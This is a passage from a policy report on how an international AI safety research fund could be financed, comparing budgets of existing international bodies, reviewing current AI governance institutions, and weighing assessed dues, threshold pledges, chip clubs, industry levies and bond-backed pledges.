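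The ozone fund's costs should also fall when its work is nearly done. The experts expect it to need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600 million to $700 million for 2033–2035. Donors may find it easier to pay for something that will end. AI developers keep releasing new models, so the cost of testing them is more likely to grow.

### How large the gap is

Jones's lower benchmark, 1% of American GDP, is about $300 billion a year. That is more than 80 times the UN's regular budget, about 34 times its regular and peacekeeping budgets combined, and roughly 70 times what all six bodies in the table raise or spend in a year. Even the $10 billion fund would be larger than the UN's two budgets combined.

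Governments send larger sums through international bodies for some purposes. In 2024 the United States gave the whole UN system $14.27 billion, Germany gave $4.78 billion and Britain gave $3.08 billion, according to the UN. Dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping made up only a small part of the American total. Much of the rest was voluntary money for emergencies such as hunger and war, where donors can see who needs help and can stop paying whenever they like.

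Climate change is the only shared risk for which governments have agreed to a target as large as Jones's figure. In 2024 they set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, about 1% of world GDP. But these totals can include loans and private investment, and no single body will collect the money.

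International public funding for climate adaptation is about a tenth of the estimated future need. Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide* (2026) cites a UN estimate that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to a warmer climate. In 2024 they received $28 billion to $32 billion in international public finance for adaptation. Adaptation mostly protects the country that carries it out, so donors have less reason to pay for it than for a global public good. Still, funding remains this low after decades of negotiations over a danger that nearly all governments recognize.

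A smaller programme would be closer to what international bodies have raised before. Shulman and Thornley proposed that the United States spend up to $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance. If that were 22% of a common budget, the total would be about $4.5 billion. That is more than the UN's regular budget and perhaps as much as the world now spends on AI safety research, but less than governments already pay for peacekeeping. The Multilateral Fund, the Global Environment Facility and CERN are precedents for a body with a budget of $300 million to $1.5 billion.

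Governments might still be able to pay $300 billion. Nobody has asked them for that much, and a body may have a small budget because it has a small job. NATO's members spend far more than $300 billion on defence every year, but nearly all of it goes to their own forces, under their own command. They have been much less willing to give money to a body they do not control.

### The bodies that are missing

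All of these bodies still exist, so the comparison leaves out the failures. By the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have ceased to exist. Other bodies were proposed but never created. In the 1950s, poorer countries asked for a large UN fund for economic development in which each state would have an equal vote. The rich countries refused and in 1960 put their money into a new branch of the World Bank, where votes depend partly on contributions.

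Ecuador's Yasuní trust fund was much like a voluntary fund for a global public good, and it failed. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní rainforest untouched if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By 2013 the fund, which the UN Development Programme managed, had received about $13 million, and Ecuador gave up the plan. Donors doubted that a later government would keep the promise, so free-riding was probably not the only reason for the shortfall.

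American records are broader and include organisations that lost their funding. Schaefer (2026) counted 279 international bodies that received American money at least once between 2015 and 2024. Only 97 received it every year. The other 65% were not all failures, because some had only a short job to do. Still, a new body could not assume that its largest donor would pay every year. Since 2024, the United States has decided to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system.

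Looking only at survivors can hide successes too. The smallpox campaign, for example, ended because it had eradicated the disease.

On balance, the missing cases should make a founder more cautious. Governments have financed small technical bodies for decades, but an unknown number of similar ones failed or never began, so a new body's chances are worse than the histories of CERN and the IAEA suggest. The missing cases also give no reason to expect that a new body could raise hundreds of billions of dollars. If the bodies that lasted have never received that much, the ones that collapsed probably didn't either.

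## Why existing international bodies have not funded AI safety research

Governments have created several international forums and organisations for AI since 2024, but none has a substantial budget for safety research. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats" (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). A week later, in his last General Assembly address in office, he urged world leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). But the AI fund he has proposed would pay for things other than safety research.

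### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN's two main AI bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) founded both bodies in August 2025 and gave one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and produce one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution gives them no money to commission new experiments.

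The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI. Neither body deals with military uses of AI. The UN's staff have to support both "within existing resources", meaning without a new budget. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, for example to pay for delegates' travel.

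The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its first report there, which warned that reliable ways of controlling AI agents were falling behind the agents' abilities. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

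The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the diplomats who chaired the Dialogue saw growing agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these areas concerns who should pay for safety research.

### The $3 billion fund

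Guterres's fund began with an advisory body he had appointed, which in September 2024 recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that can build and adapt AI systems and those that cannot. In the Global Digital Compact, member states then asked him to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI "capacity-building", which includes skills, equipment and institutions. They asked only for options, so none of them had to pay for one. *Objective 5.9*, the United Nations web page that tracks this request, marks it as completed because he submitted a report.

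That report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. It estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from the lowest tier to the next within two to four years. The money would pay for computing power, data, training, models and national AI strategies. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 states the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million.

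UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres called for the full $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He described it as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. He presented the fund again in Geneva in July. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described it as something he "has called for", and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money.

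Some of this spending might make AI safer. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade body, reports that developing countries need help evaluating AI systems and reporting incidents. A regulator with trained staff and some computing power could test a chatbot in local languages before hospitals use it. But the fund's stated purposes do not include research into keeping frontier models under control.

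### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. No Western country joined, as The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* points out. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

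The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is meant to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", so its purpose could include safety research. Its other stated objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement's aims and the organisation's legal status and headquarters, but doesn't mention dues, a budget or research spending. It is therefore unclear whether members will owe assessed contributions or China will pay most of the costs.

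The clearest promise made around the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization was President Xi Jinping's offer of 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years. Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues helped to organise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, although Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten among the founders. The organisation is only a few months old, so its programme may still change.

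### Safety institutes, the OECD and the World Bank

The body closest to technical safety work is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States helped set up in November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes its work as joint testing and safety evaluation of frontier models. This work is also diplomatic, because if the British and Japanese institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out why before either government writes a rule based on its own test. But each government pays for its own institute, and the network does not pool their budgets.

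The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published principles for AI and a standard way of classifying AI incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use its database to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of that rise may come from better reporting. A funder can use such records to choose what to work on, but the OECD collects information and advises governments, and it would need a new programme to finance research on a large scale.

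The World Bank and other development banks have large budgets and already finance some AI projects in poorer countries, but they mostly lend. Loans suit a data centre that can earn enough to repay them. They would suit alignment research badly, because a country that borrowed $100 million for it would have to repay the full amount, although most of the benefits would go to other countries. The World Bank could still manage grants for safety research if donors supplied the money, as it does for the Pandemic Fund.

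### Mandates and developing countries' priorities

These bodies exist mainly for discussion, advice and development, so most of them would need new mandates before they could spend much on safety research. But governments wrote the current mandates and can change them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisions in international work on AI, even though companies and campaign groups take part. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027. If there were no other obstacles, the wording of the mandates might delay a research fund by a year or two but would not prevent one.

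Most governments want the UN to help them catch up on AI, and the mandates reflect this. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that developing countries were worried that AI was moving so fast that they might never catch up.

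Many of these countries have also had little part in setting the safety agenda. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. A government whose schools lack internet access can reasonably prefer to connect them before paying for research on models built in California.

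This preference would remain even if the UN had plenty of money and the great powers got along. It explains why Guterres's fund is for capacity-building, but not why rich countries have not created a separate fund for safety, which they could do without poorer countries' money. If rich countries offered $1 billion in new money for safety research, poorer countries would lose nothing by accepting, though they would have good reason to object if the money came out of aid budgets.

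Even the people who led the safety discussions at Geneva have asked for a different kind of fund. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (September 2026), Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed a trust fund like the one that supports the IPCC, the climate science panel. It would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money to take part in meetings like the Dialogue. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also called for independent tests of new AI systems before release.

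Such a fund could be worth having, because a minister who cannot afford to send an expert to Geneva has little influence over what the tests should detect. But the fund would pay for participation, not research, and the IPCC's own budget is very small.

### The United States and China

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States also sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke mostly about AI adoption and economic growth. It did not stop the creation of the UN's new bodies, however, because the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote.

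The United States supports some safety testing at home. Its AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The United States therefore objects to international control more than to testing. A fund that only gave grants would control nobody, so it might meet less resistance than a UN regulator, though the United States would still have to be persuaded to pay.

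American opposition alone would be a serious obstacle, because no other country could easily replace the United States as a contributor and most of the leading developers are American. But American opposition cannot explain why there is no international fund at all, since the other members would owe 78% of the dues on the UN's scale.

China has taken the opposite position in public. Xi presents the Shanghai organisation as an answer to the developing world's call for a larger role in AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 framework, written with contributors mostly from Chinese institutions, places the UN at the centre of AI safety governance. China could fund that idea, but it has put its effort into the new organisation in Shanghai. Xi has also said AI must remain under human control.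 Experts at the forum disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence.

Each power is now gathering its own partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and minerals for AI. In July 2026 it invited applications for three projects, worth $1 million to $50 million each, for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. Several of the experts feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would split other countries into two camps. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

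Even if the United States accepted a role for the UN, the United States or its rival could still refuse to pay for research that might help the other, or insist that its own institutions do the work. But rivals can finance a common body when it does something they both want, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the IAEA. A fund for verification methods would have a better chance than one that required both countries to open their best models to the same laboratory.

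### Lack of cash

The UN is cutting jobs because members owe it billions of dollars, so it is not surprising that the panel and the Dialogue received no new budget. But a small research programme would need only a small share of the UN's budget. The grants in the first round of Britain's Alignment Project came to roughly 1% of the UN's regular budget for 2026. The UN could fund a programme of that size if members thought it important enough to cut something else.

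Guterres's fund is a useful test of the other explanations. Its purpose fits what most governments say they want, it needs no power over American companies, and member states asked for the plan, yet it still seems to have no money. A fund for safety research would face the same difficulties and some new ones. However, Guterres's fund is only a proposal, and donors may be waiting for its rules or for his successor.

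Large pledges in this field are often unfunded. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the UN's 2025 report warns that several such announcements did not identify a clear source of funding.

Some donors pay for AI projects that benefit the public, but through organisations outside the UN. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* reports that Current AI, a partnership of governments, technology companies and foundations, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It funds open and accountable AI, starting with projects such as better data for health care, so it is not mainly a safety fund. Its start suggests that the UN's difficulty raising money comes more from donors' reluctance to send money through the UN than from a worldwide shortage of money. That reluctance could cause a large UN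 safety fund to fail even if every other obstacle were removed.

### Expertise in a few hands

According to the panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Most of the leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that own them.

Few governments could carry out advanced safety research themselves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker in technical safety and in evaluating models. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study used public information, so it may miss work that governments keep secret.

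The UN's own funds have the same weakness. Guterres's advisory body found that they had little expertise in AI and did not always give money to recipients outside the UN, which would be a problem for a fund whose best applicants were universities and companies.

The shortage of expertise is a good reason for the UN not to build a laboratory, but a grant-making fund needs far fewer experts because it could ask outside scientists to judge proposals. The UN has already filled a 40-member scientific panel with candidates from around the world. If money and political support were available, the lack of expertise would not stop a fund from starting, though access to closed models would remain a problem.

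### The speed of AI

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the Scientific Panel on AI and began negotiating its terms in January 2025. By June they were on the third revision of the draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, 21 months after the decision to create it. It estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, their capacity would have grown between 8 and 38 times over those 21 months.

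The Dialogue is not much quicker. It meets for two days a year, and its second session is in May 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) expected its recommended outcomes to take at least the first two sessions and warned against filling the first with scripted national statements.

A universal organisation would probably be slow even if it had money and its members trusted one another, because nearly 200 governments take a long time to agree on a text. But they need to agree on a fund's rules only once. After that, a small committee could award grants every few months without asking the General Assembly. The UN's 2025 report suggests a similar arrangement for the capacity-building fund, with a steering committee, independent technical assessors and rapid payments. Slowness is therefore a strong argument against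 letting all the members choose each project, but a weaker one against creating a fund.

### Were these bodies right to stay out?

Funders were arguably right to bypass the UN, because other routes were faster. Britain's Alignment Project had chosen its first projects months before the UN's panel published its first report, and charities had been funding AI safety research for years before that. If a donor had given the UN $30 million for safety research in 2024, members might have taken most of the next two years to agree on how to use it.

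Some national institutes already have access to companies' models, and an international body doing the same work might compete with them for researchers. The panel may also be more useful if it makes no grants, because scientists who depended on its money might hesitate to criticise its reports, and governments might suspect it of exaggerating risks to get a larger budget. One expert at the forum thought the UN should coordinate existing institutions instead of building new ones.

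This argument is a good defence of what the UN did in 2025 and 2026, when it had neither the money nor the experience to do better, but it is less convincing as a case for a permanent division of labour. Institutes and charities are fast partly because they answer to few people, and those people can change their minds just as fast, as with the Alignment Project's missing second round. The American institute has only a consultative role under the executive order of June 2026, and it is unclear whether its testing will be connected to the order's early-access scheme.

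Some work is also poorly suited to national institutes. The experts largely agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes. Verification research is another example, because rival governments have to trust the results. An international fund could pay for this kind of work and leave urgent tests of new models to the institutes that already have access to them.

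## Ways to secure enough revenue

A fund for AI safety research could bill its member states, make each state's payment depend on what others pay, penalise states that stay out, or tax the AI industry. It could also borrow against future pledges and accept gifts. A tax on the industry has the best chance of raising tens of billions of dollars a year, but it would need the consent of the United States, where most of the industry is.

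### Assessed contributions

The UN's scale of assessments depends mainly on national income. A fund for AI safety could also consider how much AI computing power each country has, because the countries that build and run the most AI create more of the risk and earn more of the profit. A simple formula would give the two equal weight:

country's share = ½ × its share on the UN scale + ½ × its share of the world's AI computing power

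*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares of AI computing power as the UN panel's report, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. With those figures, the members would owe the following amounts towards a budget of $10 billion a year.

| Member | By the UN scale | By computing power | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.2 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.85 billion |
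| China | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| All others | $5.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.4 billion |

A country that pays the UN's minimum rate and has no AI computing power would owe $50,000.

Governments would argue about the computing figures because their contributions depend on them. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese state research institute that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. Under the formula, China would then owe $2.95 billion and the United States $2.65 billion. Using the Chinese count would lower the American contribution by $2.2 billion a year and raise China's by $1.2 billion.

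The fund would also have to decide who pays for a data centre that an American company owns in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where the world's AI chips are. The fund could start with estimates like these and let members challenge them.

A cap on the largest share would cancel most of the formula's effect. If no member could owe more than 22%, as at the UN, the United States would pay $2.2 billion. Spreading the difference over the other members would push China above 22% too, so China would also pay $2.2 billion. The remaining members would together owe $5.6 billion, nearly as much as on the UN scale. But without a cap, the fund would depend on the United States for almost half its income, and the UN's recent troubles began when the United States withheld its 22% share.

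An assessment binds only the states that accept the treaty, and even they can fall behind on their payments. The assessment formula divides a total that governments have already agreed on, but gives them no reason to agree on a large one.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have joined. Suppose ten equal states are each considering paying $1 billion a year, and every dollar spent brings each state 30 cents of benefits, or $3 for the group. A state that pays alone gives up $1 billion and gets back only $300 million, so nobody pays.

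Now suppose the states sign a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. Each state can pay $1 billion for $3 billion of benefits or refuse and get nothing, so joining makes it $2 billion better off. With a threshold of eight, the eighth state to join pays $1 billion for $2.4 billion of benefits. The other two get the same $2.4 billion without paying, so the treaty would probably have only eight members. In laboratory experiments, groups usually cooperated when they knew the threshold, and a treaty can state its threshold exactly.

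Barrett objects that a treaty also has to survive after it takes effect. Nobody can force a sovereign state to stay, so each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would really respond. If one of the ten left, the remaining nine would still gain $1.7 billion each by carrying on, so they would be unlikely to close the fund in protest. The state that left would get $2.7 billion of benefits without contributing, more than the $2 billion it gained as a member. Other members would have the same reason to leave.

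Departures would stop once four members remained. If one of those four left, the other three would each be paying $1 billion for $900 million of benefits, so they would stop paying too. With four members, the fund would have $4 billion a year instead of $10 billion, and the ten states together would gain $8 billion instead of $20 billion.

A large treaty can be stable when there is little to gain from it. If each dollar brought each state only 11 cents, all ten would stay, because if one left, the other nine would together get back only 99 cents for each dollar they put in. But each would be only $100 million better off. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little more than the members would have done anyway.

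The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had both problems. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States refused to ratify it, so the treaty needed Russia's ratification and took effect in 2005 after Russia agreed. Canada later withdrew when it was far from meeting its target.

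Barrett's argument is less discouraging if states can punish members that leave, or if they can offer members something besides the research. It still means that a threshold is better at starting a fund than at keeping it going. The threshold should also not be based on computing power. Countries other than the United States have only about a quarter of the world's total, so requiring a larger share would give the United States a veto. A fund could instead start once 15 states had together promised $2 billion a year.

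With matching, each state's payment triggers payments by others. In the example, suppose nine states each promise to add 30 cents to every dollar that the tenth pays. The tenth state's dollar leads to $3.70 of research, which is worth $1.11 to that state, so it gains by paying. Each of the nine gets the same $1.11 for its 30 cents.

An American law has had a similar effect on the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The law has limited the United States to a third of all contributions, so every $2 from other donors lets the United States give another $1. The fund has raised several billion dollars a year, much more than most bodies that rely on voluntary contributions. But the law only sets a maximum, and Congress can give less. A match also raises little extra money if the matching state would have given the money anyway.

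### Clubs that penalise outsiders

To discourage free-riding, Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members. His modelling suggested that a small tariff could sustain a large club when the carbon price was modest, but that this became much harder at higher carbon prices.

The same is true of a fund. In the 23-country example, a small country would owe $1 billion a year at the right level of spending. If it left and the others kept paying, it would lose only about $10 million a year in benefits, so the penalty would have to cost it at least $990 million a year. A 3% tariff would do that if the country bore the full cost and exported at least $33 billion a year to members. The second-largest country would owe $30 billion a year and lose about $11 billion in benefits by leaving, so the same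 tariff would have to apply to more than $640 billion of its exports a year to keep it in. The tariff would also break current trade rules and raise prices for consumers in member countries.

An AI club could withhold chips instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier models. He points out that for many of the steps in making the chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Members could also make payment of dues a condition for importing chips.

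This threat would work on countries that want AI but cannot make the chips. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal in AI computing, although they were leaders in older kinds of supercomputing. A club could also deny outsiders access to a shared computing centre, early warnings of dangerous weaknesses or members' best models.

The threat would be much weaker against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China already gets few of the best American chips. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, the chip company Nvidia assumes in its latest forecast that it will sell no data-centre computing products to China. A club could offer to restore that access in return for dues, but American officials who regard the chips as a military advantage would probably refuse. The United States is home to the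 companies that design the leading chips. Taiwan manufactures those chips and the Netherlands supplies essential machines for making them, but neither is likely to cut off a country it relies on for defence.

A chip club could therefore collect dues mainly from middle-sized and smaller importers, and only if the United States led it. Its leverage may also fade. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to build leading models with far less computing power. Countries shut out of the club would have a reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

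### What a 1% levy would raise

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what Jones's suggested tax on AI chips would raise. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products, including networking equipment as well as chips. At that rate, annual sales are about $430 billion. If buyers did not cut back, a 1% tax would raise about $4.3 billion a year, which is more than the UN's regular budget.

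A levy on the largest buyers' investment would raise more. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects. A 1% levy on $720 billion would raise $7.2 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that those four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. At that pace, the same levy would raise $9.2 billion a year. This spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. It also includes many of Nvidia's chips, so the revenue estimate cannot simply be added to that for the previous levy.

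A 1% levy on revenue from AI would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of sales, but tax officials would have to decide which sales count. Google, for example, sells its models directly and also uses AI in search, YouTube and advertising. Companies could avoid a levy on direct sales by giving their models away with other products, but extending the levy to all products that use AI would tax a great deal of ordinary advertising.

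The government could also charge for computing capacity, regardless of the price of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. An annual charge of $200 per H100 of capacity would raise $4 billion, and a charge of $1,000 would raise $20 billion. As the title indicates, developers of frontier models use less than half of this capacity, so most of the money would come from companies whose systems may pose little risk of catastrophe.

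All of these yields would rise and fall with the AI boom. A year earlier, Nvidia's data-centre sales were less than half as large, and a 1% levy would have raised about $2 billion a year. In a November 2026 survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months. A research fund that relies mainly on a levy should save part of the money in good years so that it can keep paying for projects when revenue falls.

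A 5% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $21 billion a year. A 70% levy would raise $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP, if sales did not fall, but they surely would. Even a fairly high levy would therefore cover only a small part of what Jones recommends. It would also slow AI down, which might reduce the danger directly but would delay the benefits.

### Who would collect it

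An international body has no tax inspectors, so national governments would have to collect a levy and pass the money on. Proposals for a single worldwide tax have never won global support, according to Brookings (2016).

The United States could by itself impose a levy on Nvidia's worldwide sales, because the company is American. But it could keep the money, and Congress would have to vote to give any to an international fund. Taiwan could charge the factories that make the chips, but it is not a member of the UN and might need a special arrangement to take part in a UN-style body.

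Countries could instead tax the chips that enter their borders. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that the United States had 67% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2024, measured by electrical power, and would have 73% in 2030 under announced plans. If every country except the United States charged 1%, they would raise roughly $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion a year at present sales. If China didn't take part either, they would raise closer to $400 million. Europe could add little by itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana.

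Companies would try to avoid the levy. They could build their next data centre in a country that does not charge it, or rent computing power there. Google designs chips for its own use, so there may be no sale to tax. A seller could also lower the price of its chips and charge more for software. Taxing computing capacity instead of chip sales would deal with the last two problems, but governments would have to know what is inside each data centre. Few companies would move a data centre to avoid a 1% levy, because electricity costs and permits matter much more, but many would move one to avoid a 20% levy.

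### The airline ticket levy

The best working example of an international levy is a small charge on airline tickets. Each participating country sets the charge in its own law, airlines collect it from departing passengers, and the government passes on the proceeds. In France, the charge began at €1 for an economy ticket within Europe and €4 for a flight to another continent. Most of the money has gone to Unitaid, which Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and Britain founded in 2006 to help poorer countries get better treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria.

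The airline ticket levy did little harm, although airlines had strongly opposed it. Leading Group's *Fiche d'information relative à la taxe sur les billets d'avion* (2023) says it raised €162 million to €175 million a year in France, and that the French national auditors found no loss of air traffic or airline jobs.

However, few countries followed France. Global Policy Forum (2006) reported in the levy's first year that 19 countries had agreed to charge it, but Unitaid lists only ten that have ever contributed through one, and not all ten did so at the same time. Bertrand, Castella and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of France's contribution to Unitaid (2006-2022)* that Unitaid had received $3.92 billion over those years, 56% of it from France. Unitaid's total receipts averaged about $230 million a year, and more than two-thirds of its budget has come from levies.

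A levy can provide steady income for many years without a treaty, but one country may end up paying most of it. France could impose its ticket levy alone because passengers leaving from Paris cannot easily avoid it. The United States is in a similar position with chips, since customers have few alternatives to Nvidia. Other countries lack this advantage because developers can train models almost anywhere. An AI levy that raised as much as the ticket levy would also fund only a few hundred projects a year of the size supported by Britain's Alignment Project.

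### The shipping charge

In 2025, governments came close to adopting a global levy on shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft charge that April. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Approves World's First Industry-Wide, Truly Global Carbon Fee* (2025) describes two limits on the greenhouse gas a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide between the stricter limit and the looser one, and $380 for each tonne above the looser limit. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

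The plan took ten years to negotiate, and the United States and Saudi Arabia have since held it up. Before the October 2025 meeting meant to adopt the charge, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported it, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025) reports that members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the plan.

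The next attempt also ended without a vote, on 4 December 2026. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that members will negotiate over a new text in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to start complying in 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could have damaged unity and made the rules harder to write and enforce later.

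The new text may also raise less money. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions, and even earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. An AI levy could also raise less if companies were allowed to spend the money on their own safety teams. Some of that spending would be useful, but companies would choose projects that helped their products and might count work they had already planned.

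Unlike an AI fund, the IMO already regulated its industry, had a treaty it could amend, and had members that had agreed on a target for emissions. Most of those members still support the charge, but adopting it takes a two-thirds majority, according to Dialogue Earth. The United States delayed this charge on an industry it does not dominate. It would have far more power to stop a levy on AI, because most of the chips, data centres and leading developers are American. An American administration that wanted the levy could also do far more to make it work.

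### Borrowing against future pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) turns long-term promises into money for vaccines now. Governments, including Britain and France, sign legally binding pledges to pay set amounts over many years, some for 20 years or more. IFFIm sells bonds, gives the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and repays investors as the governments' payments arrive. It sold its first bonds, worth $1 billion, in 2006.

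If governments promised an AI safety fund $1 billion a year for 20 years, the fund could borrow at most about $13.6 billion today at 4% interest. It would borrow less than that, to protect investors in case a government paid late. The governments would still pay $20 billion in total, and the difference would go to investors as interest.

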